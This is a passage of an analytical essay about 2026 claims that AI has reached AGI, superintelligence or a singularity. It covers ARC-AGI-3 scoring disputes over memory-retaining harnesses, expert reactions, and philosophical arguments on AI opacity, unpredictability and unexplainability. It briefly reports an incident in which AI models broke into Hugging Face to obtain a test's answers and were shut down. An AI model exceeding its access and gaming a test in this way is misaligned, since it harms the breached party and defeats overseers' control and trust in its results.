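| What carries over between requests | Notes that the model chooses to keep | The model's hidden reasoning state, with long conversations compressed |
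| Astra's best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | $26,098 | $18,817 |
| Score with reasoning effort set to "none" | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better in the second harness with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the first at maximum effort. Memory therefore seems to explain most of the gap between the two headline scores.

The disagreement over which harness is fair began before Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that the official harness made its models look worse than they were. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning. The complaint has some merit, because human players don't forget their thoughts after every move. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should manage with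 the minimal interface, and that comparing models from different companies requires testing them all under the same conditions. It now publishes both scores.

Much of the press coverage compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. TNW had itself printed this misleading comparison at launch. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement, as TNW says.

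Results from other companies' harnesses further weaken the higher figure as evidence about Astra in particular. Strands Agents claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scores 30.16% on the standard harness, scores 99.95% on the harness Strands makes. If this vendor's claim about its own product is right, a near-perfect score does not distinguish Astra from models that nobody credited with starting an AGI era.

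ARC Prize was still impressed. OpenAI's launch post quotes Greg Kamradt of the foundation calling Astra the best model it had ever tested. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its maximum setting needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. This surprised the foundation, which had expected people to remain more efficient than machines.

Yet ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its definition of AGI requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games cover only a narrow range of skills. They also have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most problems outside a test. The foundation did not change its standard in response to the result, since it had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

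Two Australian researchers raised related objections in Information Age. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said the test measures fluid intelligence and adaptability, which are only part of human intelligence. He was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thinks AGI has no definition stable enough for anyone to judge whether Astra meets it, whatever Astra scores.

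One detail of the dispute does concern human understanding. Under the standard harness, Astra keeps notes in a compressed algebraic shorthand that people can read. A typical entry is an instruction to extend one mechanism to length three and retract another to length two. With the Provider Adapter, OpenAI's software hides from ARC Prize the reasoning that carries over, so outsiders could inspect less of the higher-scoring run. This restriction doesn't show whether people could follow the reasoning if they saw it.

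### Superintelligence joins the argument

In November a mathematical claim brought a third term, superintelligence, into the discussion. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Two days later Musk posted that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed people to the singularity. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not say in the post which model he meant or give specific evidence, though he had praised the proof as a feat of superintelligence the day before.

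Press accounts of the proof differed. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) presented the problem as solved, while Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the claim as unverified. That article was mainly about Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who warned that people could lose control of systems that improve themselves.

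Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, mocked Musk's post. He asked why, if this was superintelligence, AI still could not drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours of practice. One reply collected by NDTV pointed out that the 17-year-old had also had 17 years of training. LeCun's objection counts against the claim that machines surpass people at virtually everything. It is irrelevant to Vinge's claim, which would be better tested by asking whether mathematicians could follow the proof.

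Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, tried to build a fuller case from that week's results. He argues that AI now produces new knowledge, that some of this knowledge goes into building better AI, and that "singularity" always meant this loop. One of his examples is an OpenAI proof from October about multiplying matrices, the basic operation of modern AI. The proof lowers an exponent from about 2.37 to at most 9/4. That exponent describes how the amount of computation grows as matrices become indefinitely large, so lowering it need not make any real AI system faster. Bauschard also reports that independent mathematicians have written up the argument and extended it, so people evidently did understand what the machine had found.

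### Who disagreed, and with what

Most of the experts who answered Altman in July judged his claim by self-improvement or by control. Business Insider asked several of them about it, and Shivam summarises their answers. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been met. In June Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, which would be an odd forecast if AI were already improving itself without human help.

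The philosopher Nick Bostrom was less dismissive. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes his comparison with falling into a black hole, where travellers who cross the horizon are cut off for good although everything "still seems the same as before." If he is right, neither Altman nor his critics could tell from what they saw around them whether the singularity had arrived. But the comparison fits irreversible change better than it fits Vinge's sense of the word, because people who could no longer follow what machines were doing would probably notice.

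Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems don't keep learning. He said working with one is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job." GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories reflects the same weakness, which is also a reason to doubt that AGI has arrived.

Riemer and Peter (2026) make a stricter version of the argument in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. A model's internal settings are fixed once training ends, so the one that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. That is true of a single model while it is running, but such a model could in principle still build a better successor. Their stronger point is that people still start and steer every round of training.

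James Barrat, who has long written about the dangers of AI, was the only one of Shivam's respondents to agree with Altman. He cited the Hugging Face breach as evidence that AI had already "slipped from our control." Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group drew the opposite conclusion from the same incident, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were still pursuing a task humans had given them and that OpenAI was able to shut them down.

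Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, complained that none of the executives had defined "singularity", and went through the possible meanings. He argued that growth has not escaped human control, because people can still switch the machines off, and that nobody has merged with a computer in Kurzweil's sense. For Good's definition, a machine that surpasses everyone at everything, he listed ten things such a system should be able to do and counted at most two that current AI can manage. The list came from a bet he had made, so he has a stake in the count. He gave only one sentence, "I don't think we are there yet", to the idea that the future has become impossible to foresee, which is the closest of his definitions to Vinge's.

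### How the terms run together

Part of the confusion comes from a timeline many people assume, in which AI reaches human level, improves itself, becomes superintelligent and so brings about the singularity. If these are all stages of one process, any sign of progress looks like evidence for every stage. Shivam explains that AGI is usually thought to come before the singularity, yet counts Huang's remark about AGI as one of "four declarations" that the singularity has started.

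Reference pages add to the problem by explaining each term through the others. In *What is the technological singularity?*, a page on IBM's website, Mucci (2024) begins with technological growth that becomes uncontrollable and irreversible, then moves to machines that far exceed human intelligence and improve themselves, and then to innovations "beyond human comprehension or control". A reader could take any of these as the definition. Mucci also says that AGI would set off an intelligence explosion that results in the first ultraintelligent machine, whereas Good had that machine come first and cause the explosion.

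Writers often credit Good with Vinge's idea, which adds to the confusion. Shivam writes that Good "described singularity in 1965", and Marcus quotes Good's paper to explain the core of the idea. As a result, evidence that machines are improving machines can seem like evidence that nobody can understand them.

Many definitions also replace understanding with control. Riemer and Peter say the term has a precise meaning, and credit Vinge with defining it as an acceleration so rapid that humans can no longer "predict or control it". ABC News mentions only control. Either can exist without the other. Meteorologists understand hurricanes quite well but can't stop them, while the operator of an opaque AI model can switch it off without knowing how it works. The Hugging Face breach may have been a failure of control, but investigators afterwards identified about 17,600 separate actions and determined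 that the models were trying to get the answers to a test.

The speakers also have something to sell. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg points out that Altman runs the company whose products he is assessing, and that calling the present moment the singularity may affect how investors, politicians and customers see OpenAI. It adds, fairly, that this doesn't make him wrong but does mean his claim needs stronger evidence. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that on 1 December Altman told an Amazon Web Services conference that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing known in the universe. OpenAI and Amazon Web Services announced an expanded partnership at the same event. A vague word is useful on such occasions because customers can take it to mean whatever impresses them most, and nobody can hold the speaker to a specific claim.

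The confusion also leads people to cite the wrong evidence. A Vesti.bg article on whether the singularity has arrived says that experts are divided, and cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. But the survey question was only about ability. A researcher who expects such machines by 2035, and is confident that people will be able to follow their reasoning, would count as expecting the great change soon. Another who doesn't expect them before 2080, but thinks specialised programs will have made science unintelligible to humans long before then, would count as a sceptic, although only this second researcher expects a singularity in Vinge's sense.

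## What exactly would humans be unable to understand?

Vinge's prediction that the world would pass beyond human understanding leaves open what people would fail to understand, and how completely. In September 1998, members of the Extropians email list, a forum for technology enthusiasts, tried to get him to be more specific. The posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) include Vinge's summary of his claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The economist Robin Hanson, who had hoped to focus the debate on Vinge's concept, complained that this seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans."

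Hanson had a point, because "less understandable" could describe a machine's circuits, its motives or the society around it. It could also cover anything from what a person could understand after a week of difficult reading to what no human could ever understand.

### Six things people might not understand

Suppose a drug company uses an AI system to design medicines. People could fail to understand it in at least six ways.

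| Object | What people would not know |
|---|---|
| Internal computation | What the billions of multiplications inside the system represent |
| Reasons for one output | Why it proposed this molecule and not a similar one |
| Aims | Whether it is trying to cure patients or only to do well in trials |
| Next action | Which molecule it will propose tomorrow |
| Results | How the finished drug works in the body |
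| Course of society | What will happen to medicine, jobs and politics once such systems run most research |

An engineer could record every number inside the drug-design system and still not know why it chose a molecule, even though the computation produces every molecule the system proposes. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) quotes a similar example from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Conversely, chemists routinely explain their choices, and their colleagues check the explanations, without anyone examining the chemists' neurons.

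Understanding a result is also different from understanding the system's reasons for choosing it. Biologists might discover in the laboratory exactly how the drug blocks an enzyme, but never learn how the system found the drug. Or the reason might be simple, such as the molecule scoring best out of ten million in a simulation, while no one understands how the drug affects the body.

People can predict an action without knowing the aim behind it. They may know that a neighbour leaves home at 7:40 every morning, for example, but not where she goes. They can also understand a mechanism thoroughly without being able to predict what it will do. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, so twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or roughly 244 million. That is enough to turn an initial error the size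 of an atom into one the size of a disk. Nobody can then predict where the ball will go next, even though the physics is familiar and the ball has no intelligence.

People might understand machines well and still be surprised by how they change society. The engineers who built the first cars understood their engines very well but did not foresee the suburbs. But demographers can forecast next year's births fairly accurately without knowing why any particular couple decided to have a child, so a society full of opaque machines might still be predictable in some respects.

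### How strong is the claim?

Humphreys, a philosopher of science, distinguished two strengths of opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time, so the same program can be opaque to a customer and clear to its author.

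The weakest version of the claim that machines are incomprehensible is that nobody understands them yet. This lack of understanding can end. Humphreys accepted that some simulations would stop being opaque if mathematicians found exact solutions to the equations that scientists can now solve only by simulation.

A stronger version is that people could understand each piece of the machines' work, but the whole would be too long or too fast for them to follow in practice. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) discusses the proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations, which no human could do by hand in a reasonable time.

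Speed alone could prevent people from following all of a machine's thinking, even if every thought were of a kind a person could have. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human's that runs faster, and imagined one that thinks a million times as fast as its keepers. An hour of its thinking would correspond to about 114 years of theirs.

The strongest version of the claim is that no human mind could grasp the machines' thinking, however long it had. Vinge called such machines "strongly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was based on minds that were only faster than human ones, and that strongly superhuman minds were a better guide to the world after the singularity. It is disputed whether any thought is beyond humans in this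 way.

Humphreys's word "essential" leaves open which of the two stronger versions someone means. He applied it to ordinary computer simulations, arguing that no person or group could in practice reproduce such fast and complex calculations. Beisbart objects that the definition also leaves unclear which elements people have to know. Scientists can know large elements, such as the state of a simulated climate at a particular time, and it is doubtful that anyone needs to know elements as small as single additions.

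Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, also treats opacity as a matter of degree. This approach suits the singularity better, because otherwise an ordinary payroll program might count as beyond human understanding just because nobody has time to check every sum. Under Beisbart's proposal, understanding a result also takes more than checking it. In one of his examples, a simulation shows the sea rising by 0.44 metres. A scientist might confirm that the computer had solved the equations correctly and still not understand why the answer was 0.44.

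The claim also depends on who is trying to understand. In the 1998 discussion, Damien Sullivan said he had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747. He concluded that large companies were already superintelligences of a sort, and that the singularity had already happened as far as superhuman accomplishments were concerned. Vinge recalled that someone in the audience at the 1982 panel had made a similar remark, placing the event centuries ago. They would be right if the singularity only required something too complex for one person to understand, but the claim would then be of little interest. Boeing's engineers can each explain their own part of the aircraft and combine their explanations when something goes wrong. The more interesting claim is about what all of science together could understand.

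Finally, people might have help in understanding a machine's reasoning. Beisbart notes that the philosophers Thomas Tymoczko and Paul Teller disagreed about the four-colour proof. Tymoczko held that mathematicians could not survey it because they couldn't check it by hand. Teller replied that mathematicians had surveyed every configuration with the help of a computer. A similar dispute could arise over help from AI systems. If one AI system translated another's reasoning into steps that chemists could follow and test, the chemists would understand more. If it only reported that the reasoning was sound, they would have a reason to trust the result but would know no more about why it was true.

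Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines, but this would not help those who stayed as they were. The claim that machine intelligence would be beyond human understanding should therefore allow people any tool or explanation, but not a new mind.

### Knowing who will win but not how

It is sometimes easier to predict what a superior mind will achieve than what it will do next. Chess provides a way to put numbers on this. Tournament players have ratings, under a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, and the difference between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score:

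E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's lead in rating points. A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If the players are equal, d is 0 and the expected score per game is 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

At his highest rating, 2882, Magnus Carlsen would be 400 points ahead of a player rated 2482. Most players at that level are titled masters. Even so, a spectator who barely knows the rules could forecast the result of a long match between them quite well by looking up their ratings.

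Predicting Carlsen's moves would be much harder. If the spectator could guess each move correctly half the time, independently of the others, the chance of guessing all 40 of his moves in a game would be one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, describes this combination and names it after Vinge. As an agent becomes more capable, an observer grows less confident of its exact actions and more confident of their final outcome. For example, anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not predict every move. But they knew it was searching through possible sequences of moves for a way to win.

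Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the qualification that programmers lose the ability to predict such moves "without machine aid". If a program involves no randomness, they could find out its next move by running an identical copy, but they might still not understand the reasons for the move.

Unpredictability alone is not a sign of intelligence, as another of Arbital's examples shows. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. On any given turn, the observer has the same expectations about both programs' moves. But the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue, which will sooner or later make a blunder that the observer had thought possible but unlikely.

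Deep Blue makes a move only if it rates that move above all the alternatives, so an unexpected move probably has an advantage that the observer missed, whereas RandomBlue's unexpected moves are probably bad ones drawn at random. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises*, an essay on the same theme, noted that a player who moves at random is also hard to predict, but each surprising move makes the opponent more confident of winning.

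RandomBlue would play better if the observer improved. Another commenter suggested building such a program from the former world champion Garry Kasparov's forecasts of his own moves, and expected it to play extremely well. If the forecaster had solved chess, the program would play perfectly. Vingean uncertainty therefore depends on the gap between the observer and the player. It can disappear in a game as simple as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best moves and no machine can surpass them.

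Roman Yampolskiy, one of the experts who rejected Altman's announcement, makes a stronger claim about prediction. He says he has proved that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives (Yampolskiy, 2019). Even if his proof is correct, it covers only those actions, so people might still be able to foresee the outcome or learn the reasons afterwards.

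### When nobody knows the goal

The chess forecast depends on everyone agreeing what counts as a win. A rating summarises past results, so it requires a scoring rule and a record of games against other rated players. There is no such rating for running an economy, because people disagree about what a good result is.

*Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, describes a visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. He has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, and believe that his friend plans well enough and knows the city well enough to get there.

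Now suppose a passenger is in a stranger's car and doesn't know where the driver wants to go. The driver's skill makes reaching the destination more likely, but it no longer helps the passenger predict what the destination is. The probability of a particular outcome is roughly the probability that the driver is aiming for it, multiplied by the probability that a driver aiming for it would succeed. If the driver has one known goal and a success rate of 0.99, the passenger can be 99% sure of the outcome. If there are a thousand equally likely destinations, the probability of each is only about 0.1% at the same success rate.

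A goal also has to be specific for people to predict the outcome from it. "Win at chess" leaves no doubt about which final positions count, but "keep people healthy" might lead to better hospitals, compulsory exercise or a ban on motorcycles. Someone who knew a superintelligent machine had this health goal, and trusted its ability, could expect people to live longer but would have little idea what their lives would be like.

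Observers could try to infer a machine's goal from what it has achieved before. Arbital suggests looking for a compact description of what its past actions led to and expecting similar consequences in future. This works to some extent, but several goals can fit the same record. A driver who has gone to the airport on ten successive Mondays might have been collecting passengers or visiting the café next door, and these goals would predict different behaviour if the café closed.

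It may also be easier to recognise a machine's methods than its goal. Arbital argues that explorers who found a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Almost any large project needs energy, so people could similarly guess that an AI system was building power stations to get energy, but they would still not know whether it meant to use that energy for medical research or for something they would hate.

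Hal Finney, a participant in the 1998 discussion, thought that even a very limited mind could make useful predictions about a superior one. People often compare humans facing superhuman minds to insects facing humans, and conclude that humans will understand nothing. Finney pointed out that butterflies avoid large animals, including people, which helps them when someone tries to catch them. Lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans without predicting much of what humans do. He expected people to draw some simple conclusions about their successors in the same way. This is a fair objection to the claim that people would know nothing at all, but such simple conclusions would offer limited protection, since avoiding large animals doesn't help a butterfly when a farmer ploughs up its meadow.

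### Unreadable machines and superior minds

People can fail to understand a machine even if it is no smarter than they are. *How the machine thinks* distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. A company or government may keep the method secret, the people affected may lack the technical knowledge to follow it, or the method may be hard to follow because of how machine-learning algorithms work and the scale at which they operate. A spam filter that catches only half the spam can be just as hard to understand as one that catches nearly all of it.

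Vinge's singularity, by contrast, requires superhuman thought. A mechanism can be unreadable even if its reasoning is ordinary or it doesn't really reason at all, but people might be unable to understand superhuman thought even if nothing were hidden from them.

One way to separate the two is to imagine a perfect translator that turns everything a machine computes into clear language. If the drug-design system were combining a few known facts about enzymes, any competent chemist could follow the translation, and the only obstacle would have been reading the machine's mechanism. If the best chemists studied the translation for years and still couldn't see why one idea led to the next, the obstacle would be the reasoning itself. No such translator exists, so it may be hard to tell which obstacle people face, especially when a machine is both unreadable and highly capable.

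Researchers struggle to read the internal workings of today's models, but that alone is not a sign that the singularity is near, because much weaker models are hard to read too. Progress in reading them would not rule out a singularity either, since it might reveal ideas that people couldn't follow. A machine can also outperform people with a mechanism they can understand, as route planners and Deep Blue do.

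### The claim that would count as a singularity

A precise version of the claim has to specify the cause, the object and the strength of the failure to understand. *Machines that think better than any human come to direct much of what happens in the world, and the best human specialists, working together with every available tool and explanation and as much time as they want, cannot work out the machines' reasons or aims, or foresee even in outline where events are heading.*

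The full definition requires the machines' aims to be obscure, because if people knew that the machines had a specific goal and could reach it, they could foresee at least part of the future. It does not require every circuit to be mysterious or every move surprising. People follow each other's reasons without reading each other's brains, and a chess fan can foresee a win without foreseeing the moves. A machine that cured diseases by incomprehensible methods but reliably did what doctors asked would not meet the full definition.

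Allowing people unlimited time is the most demanding part, because it rules out cases in which they have only fallen behind. If the machines stopped work and specialists could catch up in thirty years, many people would still call it a singularity. It would feel like one at the time, but a long enough pause could undo it.

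## Does greater-than-human intelligence imply that humans cannot understand it?

To many people, Vinge's claim hardly seems to need an argument. If machines become smarter than everyone, then naturally nobody will be able to understand them. But getting from the first statement to the second takes several steps:

1. Machines will surpass humans in every intellectual activity.
2. To predict each choice that a better thinker makes, people would have to be able to find those choices themselves.
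3. So humans will be unable to predict the machines' choices.
4. So humans will be unable to understand the machines.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3. A student may be unable to predict the next line of a teacher's proof, yet understand it once the teacher explains it. The argument also needs the premise that nobody, including the machines, could explain the machines' reasons to humans. Without that premise, superhuman intelligence would make events harder for people to predict, but they might still understand those events afterwards.

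### Predicting a better thinker

Vinge's case begins with the limits of forecasting. His 1993 essay compares the arrival of superhuman machines to the rise of humans. Other animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tested in the real world. Humans can imagine the consequences of an action and reject bad ideas without trying them, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines could run such simulations faster still. All human experience of change comes from the time before such machines, so past trends might be a very poor guide to what happens after they arrive.

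Vinge had met this problem in his own fiction, and by 1993 he thought that more and more science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". Even an empire spanning the solar system now seemed to belong to a future they could not foresee.

This is a good reason to distrust long-range forecasts. But a novelist writing a convincing superhuman detective has to invent deductions that no human would make, while a reader only has to follow them. People who lived alongside superhuman machines would be more like the reader, provided that they had access to the machines' reasons and could follow them.

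Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tries to prove step 3 outright, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats his proof word for word. It is a proof by contradiction, so it starts by supposing the opposite of what he wants to show:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
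3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. So no person can accurately predict its decisions.

This proof works only if "accurately predict" means getting every decision right. Someone who predicted 95% of a superintelligence's decisions might miss all the brilliant ones, and could therefore be far less intelligent than the machine without contradiction. The proof shows at most that some decisions are unpredictable, and it doesn't establish how many.

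The third line also assumes that the person makes the predictions unaided and in time to use them. If a team took a thousand years to work out by hand what a program would decide in its next second, nobody would call them as smart as the program.

Yampolskiy accepts most of these limits. He says that people may still do better than random guessing, and suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. He also distinguishes unpredictability from incomprehensibility, so his proof, even if sound, supports the argument only as far as step 3.

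### How much would stay predictable?

*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes a public test of the concept that Hanson organised in 1998. He invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and a debate followed on the Extropians email list. Vinge noticed that most of the critics he usually met doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human, whereas this group mostly doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

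Several contributors argued that general principles would allow some predictions. Bostrom, in a comment quoted by Yampolskiy, expected a superintelligence to spread through space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he thought economic theory should make some of their behaviour predictable. He also thought people might be able to choose the machines' values. Because superintelligent machines would be very good at getting what they valued, a forecaster could list the values that influential people were likely to hold at the time and expect the world to settle into one of a fairly small number of corresponding states.

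The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and thought it ridiculous to claim that nobody could make useful predictions. Before an election, nobody is certain who will win, but there can still be good reason to think one candidate much more likely to win than another. He suggested starting with what the laws of physics rule out, since those laws would apply to any mind. If nothing can send a signal faster than light, for example, a superintelligence can't either. Vinge agreed in his replies that Nielsen had found some clearly stated goals that would remain out of reach.

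In an email headed *Re: The Singularity*, Hanson presented one of his own mathematical papers as predictions, derived from first principles, about an important aspect of behaviour after the singularity. He added that even if people knew nothing about a subject, they might still learn something by studying it.

These replies convincingly rebut the claim that people could foresee nothing at all, but the predictions mostly cover the outline of events. Someone who knew that machines were spreading through the galaxy at half the speed of light would still not know what they were doing there. Bostrom's more detailed forecast depends on the builders giving the machines the values they intended, and he conceded that the builders might make a serious mistake. He added that even if people knew a machine's goal was to create as much pleasure as possible, they might be unable to work out what arrangement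 of matter would do that.

Physics may also allow more than people think. Yampolskiy quotes an Arbital argument that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth could do, though both had the same kind of brain. Each generation has been wrong about some of the limits on what is possible, and the present one may be too.

### The comparison with animals

A dog cannot predict that its owners will remortgage their house, and it could not understand a mortgage however long they spent explaining it. It has no concepts of debt, interest or legal ownership, cannot acquire them, and does not know that it is missing anything. If superhuman machines were to humans as humans are to dogs, the missing premise would be true, and no explanation would help humans understand them.

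Vinge made this comparison repeatedly. In the 1993 essay, he wrote that Good's ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. In one of the 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues, he estimated that the coming change would be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or perhaps a goldfish, and a human. He expected this change to exceed the mental flexibility that had let people adapt to earlier technologies. He also compared it to the growth of a four-cell embryo into a child. One could call the child an enhanced embryo, but the embryo has no point of view from which to look forward to childhood.

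The comparison depends on why animals fail to understand humans. If dogs have less of some quality than humans do, then machines could have even more of it, and humans could fail to understand machines as dogs fail to understand humans. But if humans have crossed a threshold that dogs have not, there may be no second threshold above it.

Hanson argued that a mind needs to cross a threshold to understand more intelligent ones. He thought goldfish fail to understand humans mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans have general language, which lets them describe things they have never met, combine old ideas into new ones and pass them on. He pointed out that physicists and computer scientists had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work, although nothing in human evolution had prepared them for it. He saw little reason to doubt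 that the ideas needed to describe stranger minds could be explained to people too. Groups of people also already manage systems that are too complex for any one member to understand.

Sullivan made a similar point with numbers. A dog may have a built-in, rough sense of small quantities, and it can't get beyond them. Humans probably start with something similar, but they have developed a theory of infinite numbers. A machine with a built-in grasp of infinite numbers would reach that theory faster, but it would be thinking about something that people can also study.

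Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He kept the strong claim as an intuition and defended only the milder one, that progress would be qualitatively less understandable than before. He had become more sympathetic to Hanson's view over the previous five or ten years. He suggested that a superhuman being might have a conscious self not much deeper than a person's, but an extraordinarily good intuition that supplied it with answers. Humans are already somewhat like this, since most of their mental activity is unconscious. On the email list, Hanson said that it was hard to object much to the milder claim, and granted that future minds might think in radically different ways.

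The best reply to Hanson is that nobody below a second threshold could recognize it. A dog has no concept of language, so it could never guess that it lacks language. People may likewise lack some ability that they have no word for. But nobody can describe that ability or show that it exists, whereas Hanson can point to what human language does. The comparison with animals therefore makes the missing premise imaginable but gives little reason to believe it.

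### Could the machines explain themselves?

Yampolskiy (2019) addresses the missing premise in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. His main example is a lender's neural network, a program that has learned from data how much weight to give each of a hundred facts about an applicant. An explanation that listed every fact and its weight would be useless to the applicant. One that mentioned only the two most important facts would be easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed.

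He then turns this into a general proof, using the mathematics of data compression:

1. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the whole model while keeping everything relevant to the decision.
2. Explaining a decision is therefore a kind of lossless compression, which means shortening data in such a way that the original can be recovered exactly.
3. No method of lossless compression can shorten every possible piece of data.
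4. So some decisions have no explanation that is both complete and simpler than the model.

The third line is a theorem, and a small case shows why it is true. There are eight sequences of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter sequences: four with two digits, two with one digit and one with none. The eight sequences therefore cannot each have a different shorter code. The same is true at every length.

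However, the theorem establishes only that some data cannot be shortened, and such data typically looks random. Ordinary English is easy to shorten because it is full of patterns. A machine that does well in the world presumably succeeds by finding patterns, and Yampolskiy gives no reason to think that its important decisions would resemble random digits. He considers a machine that makes only decisions it can explain, and objects that its decisions would sometimes be worse. He may be right, but the loss could be anything from trivial to enormous.

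The first line is also too strict, since a short explanation can be completely accurate without mentioning everything that went into a decision. Suppose a simpler lending program adds up points and approves anyone with at least 50. One applicant gets 60 points for her income and 30 for her savings, and the other 98 facts on her form can subtract at most 35 in total, so her score can't fall below 55. "Her income and savings were enough to guarantee approval, whatever else was on the form" is then a short and accurate explanation. Another applicant might reach 50 only through dozens of tiny contributions, and his approval would have no such explanation. A neural network combines facts in more complicated ways, so fewer of its decisions might have good short explanations.

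Yampolskiy adds that people are often unable to explain themselves either. Most cannot say how they recognise a face, and in experiments, patients with surgically separated brain hemispheres confidently make up reasons for what they did. He concludes that unexplainability affects all sufficiently complex minds. If so, it already affects humans, who still understand each other well enough to run hospitals and courts. Since humans have always lived with unexplainability, it can't by itself bring about a singularity.

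His second claim, incomprehensibility, is that even if a machine accurately explained certain decisions, no human could completely understand the explanation. His reasons are partly psychological. He expects superintelligent machines to have to simplify for adults at least as drastically as parents do when they tell a five-year-old that babies come from a seed and an egg, without mentioning DNA. He also predicts that people will be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high.

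IQ tests rank people against each other, with an average of 100 and, on most modern tests, a standard deviation of 15. A score of 250 would be ten standard deviations above the average, which on a normal curve corresponds to about one person in 10²³, and far fewer people than that have ever lived. Nobody has reached 250 because of how the scale works, so the absence of such scores does not show that a person at that level could understand some concept that people with lower scores could never learn.

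Yampolskiy also states in his conclusion that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable. One of his own examples seems to refute this. He imagines a superhuman chess program that explains why it gave up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. A good player could check that explanation against every defence and understand exactly why the sacrifice works.

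### What computability theory rules out

Yampolskiy also supports his case with results from the theory of computation, which studies what computers can and cannot do in principle. These results are much more precise than comparisons with dogs, but they apply to both humans and machines.

One of them is Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of a program's behaviour, such as whether it ever prints the number 7. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no single method can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has that property.

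No method can tell, for every program, whether it ever prints 7. Suppose a checker could do this. For any program, we could build a second one that runs the first without showing its output, then prints 7 if the first finishes. Checking whether the second program ever prints 7 would therefore reveal whether the first ever finishes, and Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

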